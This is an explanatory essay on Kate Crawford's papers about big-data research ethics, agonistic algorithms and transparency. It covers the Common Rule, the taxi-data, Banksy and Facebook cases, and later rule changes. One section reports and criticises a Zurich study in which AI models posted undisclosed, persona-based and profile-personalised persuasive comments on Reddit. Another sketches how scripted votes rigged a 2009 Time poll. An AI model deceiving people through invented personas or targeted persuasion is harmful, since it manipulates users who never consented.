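# Kate Crawford's papers on research ethics, agonism and transparency in algorithmic systems

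## What are the three papers, and what debate did they enter?

Kate Crawford is a media and technology scholar who studies how large datasets and artificial intelligence affect the people whose lives they record and sort. Between 2016 and 2018 she published three papers on algorithmic systems, meaning algorithms together with the data, people, companies and rules through which they have their effects. She wrote one, on democratic conflict, alone. Another is about research ethics, and its first author is Jacob Metcalf, then at the Data & Society Research Institute in New York. The third is about the demand that companies and governments open their systems to view, and its first author is Mike Ananny of the University of Southern California.

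In the 2016 papers, Crawford's affiliations are Microsoft Research, the MIT Center for Civic Media and New York University's Information Law Institute. By the end of 2018, she was a research professor at New York University and a principal researcher at Microsoft's New York laboratory, and held a visiting chair at the MIT Media Lab, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Anticipatory Social Research Working Group Inaugural Convening* (2018).

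Crawford's earlier work was mostly about phones and social media. The publication list on her website includes papers on listening as a form of online participation and on Twitter during the Queensland floods. Two works from 2014 are direct precursors to the later papers. Crawford wrote one with the legal scholar Jason Schultz, about privacy harms that come from predictions about a person, and the other with the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, about the "flag" buttons that let users report offensive posts.

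### The papers and their dates

Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are Human Subjects in Big Data Research?*, ask whether research on existing data about people is research on people. The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, protects "human subjects" in federally funded studies. A human subject is, roughly, a living person from or about whom a researcher obtains certain kinds of information. Metcalf and Crawford argue that public data can do serious harm when combined with other data, so being public is a bad reason to exempt a study from review. The article appeared in the January–June 2016 issue of the journal *Big Data & Society* and was aimed at the first major revision of the Common Rule in decades, which the US government was then preparing. One of its cases was the 2014 "emotional contagion" study, in which Facebook altered what users saw to measure the effect on their moods.

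Crawford's paper on democratic conflict, *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, volume 41, issue 1, in January 2016. It sets out ten numbered scenes, including a woman buying books on Amazon and an online prank that wrecked a *Time* magazine poll. The title draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs lasting struggle between adversaries who accept each other's legitimacy, a view known as agonism. Crawford answers that most ranking algorithms, taken alone, look like the opposite of agonistic because they present a winner and hide the contest, but that the spaces where people build, use and game them are full of conflict.

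In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) challenge what they call the transparency ideal, the belief that seeing how a system works gives the knowledge and power needed to govern it. They list ten limitations of that ideal and conclude that seeing the code or the data is not enough to hold a whole system to account. The paper appeared online in *New Media & Society* on 13 December 2016 and in print in March 2018 (volume 20, issue 3), so some writers cite it as a 2016 paper and others as a 2018 one. The argument dates from 2016, like those of the other two papers, so none of the three can fairly be faulted for missing what happened in 2017.

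### The terms they share

Crawford defines an algorithm as a narrow process of calculation that follows a set of instructions to produce an output. One example is ranking books by the number of copies sold in the past day, which a person could do on paper. A platform is an online service, such as Facebook, YouTube or Amazon, where a company hosts what other people post or sell and uses algorithms to choose what each visitor sees.

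One of Crawford's examples shows the reason for speaking of algorithmic systems, and not just algorithms. Amazon's popularity list once counted a free copy of a book as a sale. Publishers noticed, and could raise a title's rank by giving it away in bulk. Amazon then began counting a free copy as about a tenth of a paid one. Under either rule, someone who read only the formula would have learned how Amazon counted copies, but not why a particular book was at the top.

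A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are hidden. The company may be guarding a trade secret, or the system may be so large and changeable that its own engineers cannot trace a given result. Crawford suspects that even senior Amazon developers could not say exactly how the site arrived at a particular set of "customers who bought this item also bought" suggestions. A court order might overcome trade secrecy, but it would do little to explain results that the engineers themselves cannot trace.

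Accountability here means having to answer for a system's effects to someone who can impose consequences. A bank that publishes its credit-scoring formula has been open, but it has not been held to account if no rejected applicant, regulator or court can do anything with the formula.

The papers draw on two academic fields. Science and technology studies examines how scientific knowledge and technology develop, and how they and society shape each other. A researcher in this field might watch how scientists in a laboratory come to agree that something is a fact. Critical data studies is younger and applies a similar approach to datasets, examining who collected the records, in what categories, and for what purpose. A table of arrests, for example, reflects where the police went as well as where crimes took place. In 2016, Metcalf and Crawford described critical data studies as still in its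 infancy, though they thought it had already shown that treating research data as neutral and raw is a deep mistake.

### The forerunner: "Critical Questions for Big Data"

That last claim goes back to *Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012), which set much of the agenda for the later papers. The essay offered six "provocations" about the rush to study society through huge digital records. At the time, danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, was at Microsoft Research and New York University, and Crawford was at the University of New South Wales in Sydney.

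They began by arguing that Big Data was distinguished less by its size than by a change in the capacity to search, aggregate and cross-reference data. A collection of every tweet on some topic may be smaller than a census, and nobody used to call a census Big Data. Their definition has three parts: the technology for gathering and linking data, the analysis that turns patterns into economic, social or legal claims, and a "mythology", the widespread belief that large datasets give a higher and more objective form of knowledge.

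Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, voiced this mythology in 2008 when he wrote that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves, and that researchers could drop their theories of human behaviour. boyd and Crawford replied that people make choices at every stage of working with data. They decide which attributes to count and which to discard, a step that analysts call data cleaning, and then decide what the result means. boyd and Crawford concluded that "not all numbers are neutral", but added that this does not make all interpretations equally good.

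Their most concrete example was Twitter. A handful of companies and very few researchers had access to the "firehose", the full stream of public tweets. Most academics worked from a "gardenhose" of roughly 10% of public tweets or a "spritzer" of roughly 1%, and did not know how Twitter drew either sample. It might have been random or the first few thousand tweets of each hour. A study could therefore include millions of tweets without its author knowing what they represented. Accounts also don't match people one to one, since some people run several and some accounts are automated. By Twitter's own figures, 40% of active users signed in just to read.

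Large datasets also make it easier to find meaningless patterns. boyd and Crawford cite David Leinweber's demonstration that data mining could find a strong correlation between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh. The warning is fair, though any competent statistician would have given it. They acknowledge that some of their pitfalls would seem obvious to social scientists but surprise people from other disciplines. They establish a modest point that is hard to dispute, which is that adding records does not repair a badly drawn sample. They do not show that large datasets mislead more often than small ones.

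The fifth provocation bears most directly on the later ethics paper. In 2006 a research group at Harvard began collecting the Facebook profiles of 1,700 college students to study how their interests and friendships changed. The group later released data it believed to be anonymous, but other researchers soon found that they could identify parts of it. The students had not known that anyone was collecting their profiles. boyd and Crawford argued that being able to get data does not make it ethical to use. They pointed out that a person sitting in a park is in public without seeking public attention, and that someone who posts a message to friends may be in a similar position.

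They thought it might be unreasonable to demand consent from everyone who posts a tweet. Instead, they asked researchers to hold themselves accountable to colleagues, to the people they study and to the public, and not to assume that an ethics board would do this for them, since many boards did not understand how data mining works. This advice is sensible but rather thin. A researcher with a particular public dataset learns from it that she should think hard, but not what would count as a reason to stop. Four years later, Metcalf and Crawford took up that problem by examining the regulations.

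The last provocation was about access to data. Social media companies decide who sees their data, and boyd and Crawford warned that researchers with privileged access may avoid questions the company would dislike. The warning also applies to them, since boyd already worked for Microsoft and Crawford had joined its research arm by 2013. This concern is weaker for the three later papers, which draw on public episodes and published scholarship that any reader can check, rather than company data.

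### Where the debate was going on

In May 2013 New York University held a two-day conference called Governing Algorithms. Beforehand, the organisers circulated a deliberately sceptical paper, *Governing Algorithms* (Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz, 2013), which observed that algorithms had become something of a modern myth and asked what exactly they "do". One participant, writing in *Occupy algorithms* (2013), estimated that more than a dozen disciplines were represented and thought that was probably too low. He had met anthropologists, financial analysts and philosophers as well as computer scientists.

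Parts of the three papers began at that event. According to NYU Law's account of the day, each main speaker presented a paper and other scholars replied. Gillespie presented an essay on "public relevance algorithms", which select what information counts as relevant to the public. Crawford replied with ten vignettes, which became the ten scenes of the 2016 article. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale spoke about credit scoring and high-frequency trading, work that fed into his book *The Black Box Society*. Ananny and Crawford later found that book's call to open black boxes insufficient. Ananny also took part, responding to a study of the ethics of designing a video surveillance system.

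The conference led to a special issue of *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. The contents list that Governing Algorithms (2015) posted that October puts Crawford's article next to one by Ananny on the ethics of algorithms, so the two were working on related problems a year before their joint paper came out. They had already written together about the designers of news apps and about why people leave the dating app Grindr. In February 2015, the same university institute organised a follow-up meeting, NYU Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference* (2015), with Pasquale among the opening speakers.

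Policymakers were also interested. On 17 March 2014, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy co-hosted an event on the social and ethical side of big data with Data & Society and the Information Law Institute. It was one of three events the office held with academic institutions around the country, according to Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural, & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"* (2014).

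The ethics paper grew out of a more formal body, the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, which began work in 2014 with money from the US National Science Foundation. An Experfy blog post about the council's formation lists Crawford, boyd and the informatics scholar Geoffrey Bowker among its co-directors. The council later presented Metcalf and Crawford's article as part of its own output.

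After two years of meetings, the Council issued a white paper, *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society* (Metcalf, Keller and boyd, 2016), on 23 May 2016. Its main finding was a "substantial disjunction" between existing research ethics procedures and the way big data research produces knowledge. The Council found that proposals funded under the National Science Foundation's big data programme hardly mentioned ethics outside one compulsory section. It also found few teaching cases based on dilemmas that data scientists had faced, and commissioned some. Metcalf and colleagues recommended, among other things, that ethics boards bring in members who know data science and that companies experiment with their own review bodies.

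The white paper and the ethics article agree on most points, but this is weak corroboration because Metcalf was first author of both and they came out within days of each other. The Council's internal disagreement is more informative. Its members all accepted that rules should depend on what researchers will do with a dataset, not on whether it is public. But they could not agree on whether data science should fall under the Common Rule, even though nearly all of them already thought the ethical problem was serious.

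Crawford's work soon moved from algorithms to what it takes to build and run them. In 2018, she and Vladan Joler published a map of the labour, data and natural resources behind a single Amazon Echo speaker, and her book *Atlas of AI* (2021) extended that approach to the whole AI industry. She also took public positions on policy, including in a 2019 *Nature* article whose headline called for a halt to the use of facial recognition until governments regulate it.

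## Does research on data that is already public need ethics review?

The Common Rule grew out of medical scandals. The most notorious was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission to define ethical principles for research on people. In its Belmont Report of 1979, the commission settled on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based its regulations on those principles, and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted those regulations in 1991.

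Universities and hospitals do most of the enforcement themselves, through institutional review boards (IRBs). These committees read proposed studies, weigh the risks to the people in them and check how the researchers will obtain consent. They can demand changes or refuse approval.

To decide which activities need this review, the commission distinguished research from practice. A doctor who gives a patient the usual treatment is practising medicine, but one who gives some patients one drug and some another to learn which works better is doing research. Under the Belmont Report, an activity with any element of research should be reviewed. Metcalf and Crawford base the distinction on the trust between doctor and patient. Patients assume that a doctor is acting only for their good, so they have to be told when the doctor also wants to produce knowledge for everyone else, because that assumption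 may no longer be true.

The line between research and practice can produce absurd results even in medicine. In one study, intensive care doctors followed a simple checklist of accepted precautions when inserting catheters. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, but the research team faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner. Hospitals could have imposed an untested checklist without any review, as long as they didn't study the results.

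In data science, the line between research and ordinary business is even harder to find. A company that changes its ranking formula, watches what users do and changes it again is doing both at once. It also has no duty like a doctor's to put the individual first.

### Metcalf and Crawford's argument

Under the Common Rule, a study has human subjects if the researcher intervenes in people's lives or interacts with them to get information, or uses private information that identifies them. When Metcalf and Crawford wrote, research on existing records was exempt, meaning it got minimal review, if the records were public or the researcher noted nothing that could identify anyone. In September 2015 the government proposed making much of this research "excluded", meaning it would get no review.

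Metcalf and Crawford object that all these tests concern what kind of data a researcher obtains and how, not what she does with it afterwards. That made sense when a dataset mostly stayed in the study that produced it. But data science gets much of its value from joining datasets for the first time, and the result can reveal far more than any of the parts. Their example is a researcher who links a person's social media feeds and analyses the language for signs of political views, sexual orientation or immigration status. Every post might be public, so the project would apparently have escaped review under the 2015 proposal.

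They conclude that research shouldn't be exempt from ethics review just because its data is public. This is a stronger claim than that public data is sometimes harmful, which nobody would dispute. But it can be true even if most such research is harmless, as long as an IRB can't tell which projects are dangerous by checking whether the data is public.

### The taxi data

In their best example, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released a record of 173 million cab rides, with the time and place of each pickup and drop-off, the fare and the tip. To protect drivers, the commission had hashed the medallion numbers that identify cabs, using a formula to turn each number into a meaningless-looking string. A hash is hard to reverse directly, but medallion numbers follow a few short patterns, so anyone could hash every possible number and look up the matches.

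People soon did, and could then work out a driver's annual income and guess their home address. A data scientist at Neustar combined the ride records with public material such as celebrity blogs to trace well-known actors' trips around the city. He also predicted the likely home addresses of people who visited strip clubs. Someone else looked for drivers who stopped work at Muslim prayer times and speculated about which were devout.

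Metcalf and Crawford concede that this is arguably a case of open data gone wrong, and that proper hashing might have made the drivers much harder to identify. They concede slightly too much, because better hashing would have protected the drivers' names and incomes, but someone could still have made the strip-club inference without a medallion number, from a late-night pickup outside the club and a drop-off outside a house. To prevent that, the commission would have had to blur the locations as well, which would have made the data less useful to traffic planners. The case therefore supports their main claim, since part of the harm came from a use of the data that competent anonymisation of the cabs would not have prevented.

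### Banksy and Facebook

In 2016 a group of researchers used geographic profiling, a method that police use to find serial offenders, to investigate the identity of the street artist Banksy. They compared the locations of his works in London and Bristol with addresses linked to the only suspect they tested, a man the *Daily Mail* had already named. They searched electoral rolls for the man's former homes and his wife's, and looked at where he probably went to school and played football. In an "ethical note" at the end, they wrote that they respected his privacy and had "thus only used data in the public domain". Metcalf and Crawford reply that it is hard to see how tracking a man and his family this closely respects their privacy, and they leave his name out of their article.

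The Facebook case is different because the data was not public. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. It then measured the emotional words in what they wrote. The effect was real but tiny, about one word in a thousand. Jeff Hancock, a social scientist then at Cornell University, co-authored the resulting article, so Cornell's IRB had to decide whether he had done human-subjects research.

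According to the article's editor, Cornell's review board decided that Hancock had not intervened in anyone's life because the dataset already existed when Facebook invited him to help analyse it. The article itself, however, lists him among those who designed the research. Facebook had intervened, but the Common Rule does not bind a private company spending its own money. Cornell was therefore responsible only for the analysis, and nobody outside Facebook was responsible for the manipulation. This supports the complaint about judging research by how the academic got the data, but it is not evidence about public datasets.

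### The "A/B illusion"

Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, defended experiments like Facebook's. In an A/B test, a company shows version A of something to one randomly chosen group and version B to another, and compares the results. Meyer argued that critics focus on B, the change, and forget to ask whether A, the existing practice, was any better. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their moods, and few people had demanded an ethics review of that. Meyer calls this uneven scrutiny the A/B illusion. If testing a policy brings regulation and bad publicity but imposing it untested doesn't, companies will test less or test in secret.

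Meyer also argued in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever runs the company or hospital. Meyer said people reach those positions for many reasons, but not because they magically know what works.

Metcalf and Crawford agree that the line between research and practice fits A/B testing badly, but they argue that data scientists will have to accept enforceable rules, as medical researchers did to earn the freedom to regulate themselves. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it doesn't answer Meyer's main point that rules applying only to tests discourage testing. A better answer would be to review large changes to a platform whether or not anyone is measuring the results, and Metcalf and Crawford don't propose that.

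Meyer and colleagues later tried to measure the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, which the blog post *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them* (2019) summarises. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections prints a safety checklist on doctors' badges, hangs it on the wall as a poster, or randomly assigns patients to one of the two. Participants often approved of applying either policy to everyone but disapproved of the experiment.

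Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics. Suppose Ann loves the badge and hates the poster, and Ben feels the opposite. Each policy gets a middling average score, but each person dislikes the experiment because it gives some patients the policy he or she hates. The averages then seem to show a dislike of experiments, even though Ann and Ben each dislike only a policy. The right comparison is between the experiment and each person's less favoured policy. With that comparison, the effect vanished in the seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

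Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer responded in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) with five preregistered studies in which the same people rated the policies and the experiment. Some people still approved of both policies but objected to comparing them. Nina Mazar and two colleagues at Aarhus University then took up the question, partly because officials who expect objections may give up on trials or run them secretly, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. They repeated the original study once, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) pointed out that the direct repetition had reproduced the effect. The variations had changed several things at once, including how many hospitals people rated and on how many scales.

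People are probably averse to experiments in some situations, but nobody has shown that this aversion is general. The studies also have limited bearing on the Facebook case. Their participants read about a hypothetical hospital, whereas Facebook's users found out afterwards that a company had tried to alter their moods without telling them. A person can object to that and still accept randomised trials.

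### Would an ethics board have helped?

Metcalf and Crawford write that for academic research the best way to take account of how people use data "remains the IRB". They want companies to commit more seriously to review, and mention internal committees that work from public principles. Their cases support their account of the problem better than they support review as the remedy.

The Banksy researchers told Metcalf and Crawford that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. Metcalf and Crawford could not see the board's decision, but think it likely that the board approved the study because the data was public. If so, the problem was the board's standard, and sending more projects to similar boards would not help. In the taxi case, a city agency did the damage by publishing the records, and no university board would have had any say. An IRB could only have stopped a later academic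 study, and by then anyone with a computer could have drawn the same inferences. The rule did not apply to Facebook at all.

Review also has drawbacks, some of which Metcalf and Crawford describe. Sociologists complained in 1979 that a strict consent requirement would hinder a study of racial discrimination in housing, because researchers would need permission from the landlords they suspected. A board that worries about every possible use of public data could similarly protect the powerful from scrutiny.

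The cases do support changing what boards ask. A board could ask which datasets the researcher will combine, what she expects to infer about individuals, and who would suffer if she were right or wrong. These questions would have been hard to answer for the Banksy study.

To guide such judgements, Metcalf and Crawford call for a theory of "data subjectivity", meaning an account of what it is to be a person described by data and what researchers owe that person. They don't supply one, and they leave open whether a prediction about someone counts as an intervention in her life and whether linking old records creates new data. It is also unclear who counts as a data subject. A Brazilian study they discuss matched a bank's records with Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit clustered together socially. A lender could use that result to turn down an applicant because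 of her friends, even if she was in neither dataset. A review board can't apply the idea of data subjectivity until someone settles whether the researchers owed her anything.

### What happened to the rule

The final rule, issued in January 2017, dropped the "excluded" category, and most of what it would have covered became either exempt or, by definition, not research. The rule also dropped the standard privacy safeguards that were meant to accompany the change. In the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the agencies acknowledged that the risks of studying existing data are mainly informational and that these harms "can be significant". Even so, they defended dropping the safeguards on the ground that current privacy law was adequate, according to *Federal Agencies Issue New Common Rule Regs, Delay Privacy Safeguards* (2017), a notice from EPIC,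 a privacy advocacy group that had pressed for stronger protection.

The new rule changed little for public data. Metcalf and Crawford did not get the reform they wanted, though the outcome they feared most did not happen either. Research on identifiable information is exempt if the source is publicly available, according to *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*. The rule created a "limited" IRB review, in which a board member checks only privacy and confidentiality. But this review applies to exempt categories 2, 3, 7 and 8, according to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, and public data falls under category 4.

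One provision partly addressed their worry that techniques change faster than rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), agencies must consult experts in re-identification and re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year and then at least every four years. Even counting from January 2019, when compliance became mandatory, two rounds were due by early 2024.

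It is unclear whether either took place. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes the duty and notes that artificial intelligence is making re-identification easier, but mentions no result. The official guidance on coded data, OHRP's *Coded Private Information or Biospecimens Used in Research* (2018), still carries its original date. In 2025 *Can I have your data?*, a guide to sharing brain scans, treated a new definition as a future possibility. If a re-examination happened, it seems to have changed nothing researchers would notice.

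Information still counts as identifiable only if the researcher can "readily" work out whose it is, and each board decides what "readily" means. The IRB office at UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, admits it "struggles quite a bit" with the notion. Meeder and Doerr (2025), in *Our Theater of Anonymity*, argue that almost all data can now be re-identified, so boards that assess risk by looking for names and other identifiers only appear to assess it.

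The next revision looks likely to loosen the rule. HHS said in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it was considering wider exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" to reduce the burden on investigators and boards. APLU, a university association, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposal stage in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary*. The government had not published the text by September 2026, according to Gill (2026) in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article strongly opposed to the plan. Whether the change would affect research on public data depends on what the department counts as low risk, an issue Metcalf and Crawford contested ten years earlier.

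### The Zurich experiment

A more recent case tests their argument in a different way. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments there without telling users or moderators. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

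The researchers compared three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In their draft paper, the researchers reported success rates of 17% for generic replies, 18% for personalised replies and 9% for the third kind, against about 3% for human commenters.

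The personalised replies fit Metcalf and Crawford's warning exactly, since the researchers turned years of harmless public posts into profiles and used those profiles to influence the people who had written the posts. But the profiling barely raised the success rate, and most of the anger was about the deception. The old test works well for deception of this kind. Replying to someone is an interaction, so the Common Rule would have treated the study as human-subjects research if a US university had run it with federal money.

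The study had also been through ethics review. A faculty committee at Zurich called the project exceptionally challenging, and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead even though the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators complained that the team had moved to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish. This failure of review differed from the one in the Banksy case because the committee had seen the main problems in advance, but its advice was not binding.

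In their complaint, the moderators pointed to OpenAI as a better example. OpenAI had also used r/changemyview to measure how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy. The models wrote replies to old posts, and paid raters compared them with human replies. Nobody on the forum received the models' replies. The moderators distinguished studying what people have written from experimenting on the people themselves, which is a sound distinction but a limited one. OpenAI did not ask the posters' permission either, but its test exposed them to little risk because OpenAI neither profiled them nor tried to change their minds. A board that asked only whether the posts were public would have missed that difference in risk.

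## Can an algorithm be agonistic?

Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argues that democracy cannot rest on the hope that one side of an argument will persuade the other. Crawford takes the paper's key term, "agonistic", from Mouffe's theory, and her loose use of it causes most of the paper's difficulties.

### Adversaries and enemies

Mouffe distinguishes "the political" from "politics." "The political" is the antagonism that is always present in human relations, such as hostility between groups. "Politics" is the set of practices and institutions, such as elections and parliaments, through which people try to create order despite that antagonism.

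Mouffe argues mainly against the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Both held, in different ways, that citizens could reach a rational consensus if they reasoned together fairly and set aside their particular interests. Habermas and his followers admit that real debates fall short, but they treat this as a practical problem. Mouffe thinks the ideal itself makes no sense. She argues that people bring to a debate the ways of life that formed them, and that they could not reason together without those. Any agreement therefore reflects who held power at the time and excludes somebody. She accepts compromises as a normal part of politics but objects to calling them neutral or final.

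For Mouffe, the task of democracy is to turn enemies, whom we try to destroy, into adversaries, whose ideas we fight while accepting their right to defend them. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, and no argument will settle the disagreement. A socialist and a free-market liberal who run against each other are adversaries if the loser concedes and tries again at the next election. Mouffe calls struggle between enemies antagonism and struggle between adversaries agonism.

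### Three of the ten scenes

Crawford's scenes are short and switch between theory and story. One is an extract from an interview with Mouffe. In another, a woman buys a book on Amazon called *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, and the site shows her that customers who bought it also bought a history of spam and a book on neuroscience. She wonders who these people are. When she looks up Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, Amazon suggests books by Eric Schmidt and Kevin Kelly, both of whom Morozov has publicly criticised. Perhaps the same readers admire all three, or perhaps they bought some of the books to disagree with them.

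Tarleton Gillespie uses the term "calculated public" for a group that an algorithm constructs and presents to users. It may have little to do with any group they would recognise. Amazon customers could be bitterly divided over a set of books, but the site shows only that people bought them together. Crawford adds that book-buying publics were never natural, since publishers were gaming the *New York Times* bestseller list long before Amazon existed.

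The second story begins on 15 April 2013, when two bombs exploded at the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Users of Reddit, a site where votes push posts up or down, started a forum to find the bombers from photographs. At its peak, 85,000 people were following it. Someone suggested that one suspect looked like a university student who was already missing. Hundreds of people voted the idea up, and within an hour news organisations were naming the student, who had nothing to do with the bombing. Crawford is interested in the surviving comments, which show some users warning of a witch hunt while others celebrated. The votes had made a bitter argument look like a settled conclusion.

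The third story is about a prank on *Time* magazine's 2009 online poll to find the world's most influential people. The winner was "moot", the 21-year-old founder of the message board 4chan, and the first letters of the top 21 names spelled "marblecake, also the game". Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009) pointed this out nearly two weeks before *Time* announced the result. Marblecake was a chatroom where activists had planned a campaign against Scientology.

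Each vote was a web request containing a number for the candidate and a rating from 1 to 100, and at first *Time* did not check who sent it, according to Coding Horror's *How Not to Conduct an Online Poll*. A short program could therefore vote repeatedly. The site did block any address that voted for the same person more than once in 13 seconds, so the program gave moot a high rating, spent the next 13 seconds giving his rivals low ones, and then returned to moot. *Time* later stopped the programs by adding a CAPTCHA, a test that asks voters to type distorted words. Willison noted in *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* that 4chan's users responded with their own voting page, where one person could cast up to 30 votes a minute, but *Time* still published the result.

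### Crawford's answer

The scenes support both halves of Crawford's answer. The rankings hide the contest, but it runs all through the settings around them, where engineers argue about the design, publishers and pranksters try to beat the algorithm, and companies change the rules in response. Crawford thinks agonism describes these settings well and could also be an ideal for designers.

She contrasts this with two more familiar readings. On the autocratic reading, the algorithm has sole control over the outcome. Facebook's EdgeRank, for example, selected and ordered the posts in people's news feeds out of their sight. On the deliberative reading, the result is more like a consensus. Google's PageRank treats links to a page as signs of its worth, so it seems to combine the judgements of millions of site owners into a sensible order. Lucas Introna, who studies the ethics of information technology,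 replied that PageRank is plutocratic instead, because a link from an important page counts for more. Crawford finds this convincing, but observes that much of academia works the same way. She also thinks Introna overlooks the industry of people paid to push pages up the results.

A critic's task depends on how the algorithm is read. Nobody can argue with an algorithm read as an autocrat, and reading it as a deliberation requires equal and reasonable participants, which trolls and bots are not. On the agonistic reading, anger and gaming the system are normal, and the critic looks for who is in conflict with whom. This is a real gain, because nobody could explain Amazon's rankings without the publishers who try to manipulate them, but it doesn't show that the conflict is healthy.

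### A talk page for YouTube

Every Wikipedia article has a history page, which lists each change, and a talk page, where editors argue about the changes. Crawford suggests that YouTube and Facebook adopt something similar for disputed content. If either site took down a video, visitors could still read the arguments over whether it should have stayed up.

She prefers this to calls for algorithmic transparency, which she expects to fail for two reasons. First, companies won't reveal how their algorithms work, because they fear losing their competitive edge and making the systems easier to game. Second, even a complete description would not help most people. She borrows this point from the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that if a company described every condition and exception in its handling of data, hardly anyone would read it all, let alone understand it.

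The talk page is also a kind of transparency, but it shows the reasons for a decision instead of the formula. A company can give its reasons for removing a video without publishing its code, and people can object without seeing the code. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes an explanation, which gives the facts of how a system reached a decision, from a justification, which defends the decision as right. Someone whose video was removed mostly wants a justification.

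Still, both of Crawford's reasons partly count against her own proposal. Spammers would study the published arguments, and nobody would read the discussions of millions of videos, though people would probably read those about their own. The proposal also leaves out power. A YouTube user who wins the argument can't restore the video unless the company lets her, whereas a Wikipedia editor who wins can change the article. Ananny and Crawford later included this gap between seeing a decision and having the power to change it among their ten limits of transparency.

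In the Boston case, a permanent public record of why people thought the student looked like a bomber would also have kept the accusation in circulation. A decent version of the talk page would have to remove his name and photographs while preserving the record of how the forum went wrong.

### When conflict is not agonism

By Mouffe's standard, the *Time* poll is a poor example of agonism. Adversaries accept each other's right to take part, but the automated voters drowned out everyone who voted once. Crawford describes a contest between *Time* and the hackers in which the honest voters have almost no part. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) distinguishes resistance, which evades or subverts a system, from contestation, which makes explicit demands of identifiable people or institutions. The hackers didn't ask *Time* for anything, so their prank was resistance at most.

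The false accusation fits agonism even less well. The student took no part in the argument and had no chance to answer, and his accusers saw him as a murderer, not a legitimate opponent. Agonism is also meant for disagreements that reasoning cannot settle, such as what equality requires. Whether a particular man planted a bomb is a question of fact on which votes have no bearing.

These two scenes show what Mouffe calls the political, but they don't show anyone taming it into agonism. If every setting with conflict counts as agonistic, the word covers a lynch mob as well as a parliament, and an engineer who adopts agonism as an ideal learns nothing about what to build. A stricter definition would require at least that the losers can stay in the contest and try again, as Wikipedia's editors usually can.

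Crawford's paper contains the beginnings of a reply. She writes of accepting "the common rules of the game", a phrase from the political theorist David Howarth, so she isn't recommending conflict without rules. In a footnote she cites James Tully, who sees politics as a game whose players can debate and change the rules as they play. This fits Amazon, which changed its formula after publishers exploited it, better than it fits 4chan, whose users broke the rules without proposing better ones. She also quotes William Connolly, another theorist of agonism, and may want a looser version of the idea. Mouffe, however, says explicitly that her agonism differs from Connolly's.

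Crawford's best defence is that she never presents Boston as a success. She dwells on the shame of users who deleted their posts. Her point is that the votes concealed how many people disagreed, which is true whether or not their disagreement counts as agonism.

Crawford doesn't say when somebody should stop a contest. Reddit already had a rule against posting personal information, but nobody enforced it in time. Mouffe's theory allows intervention. She argues that every decision that closes a debate excludes something, and that whoever makes it should take responsibility rather than hide behind general principles. A moderator could reasonably intervene when a crowd is accusing a private person who can't reply and the damage will outlast any correction. Moderators will sometimes suppress a true accusation this way. Removing the name but leaving the discussion up would make that mistake less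 harmful.

### Who took up the idea

Crawford's influence is easiest to see in a 2022 special issue of *Media International Australia*. Heemsbergen, Treré and Pereira (2022), in *Introduction to Algorithmic Antagonisms*, cite her paper several times, but they are more interested in people who use algorithms as weapons. One of their examples is DoNotPay, a service whose bots contest parking tickets and sue companies in small claims courts. Another is Zoomescaper, which adds crying babies or a bad echo to a user's audio to give her an excuse to leave a video call. They admit that such tactics are easily absorbed into business as usual. DoNotPay became a subscription service, and investors valued it at $210 million in 2021. A study in the same issue comes closer to Mouffe, because the Chinese food-delivery riders it follows have a common interest and an identifiable opponent. The riders use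 private chat groups to share ways of gaming their platforms' algorithms.

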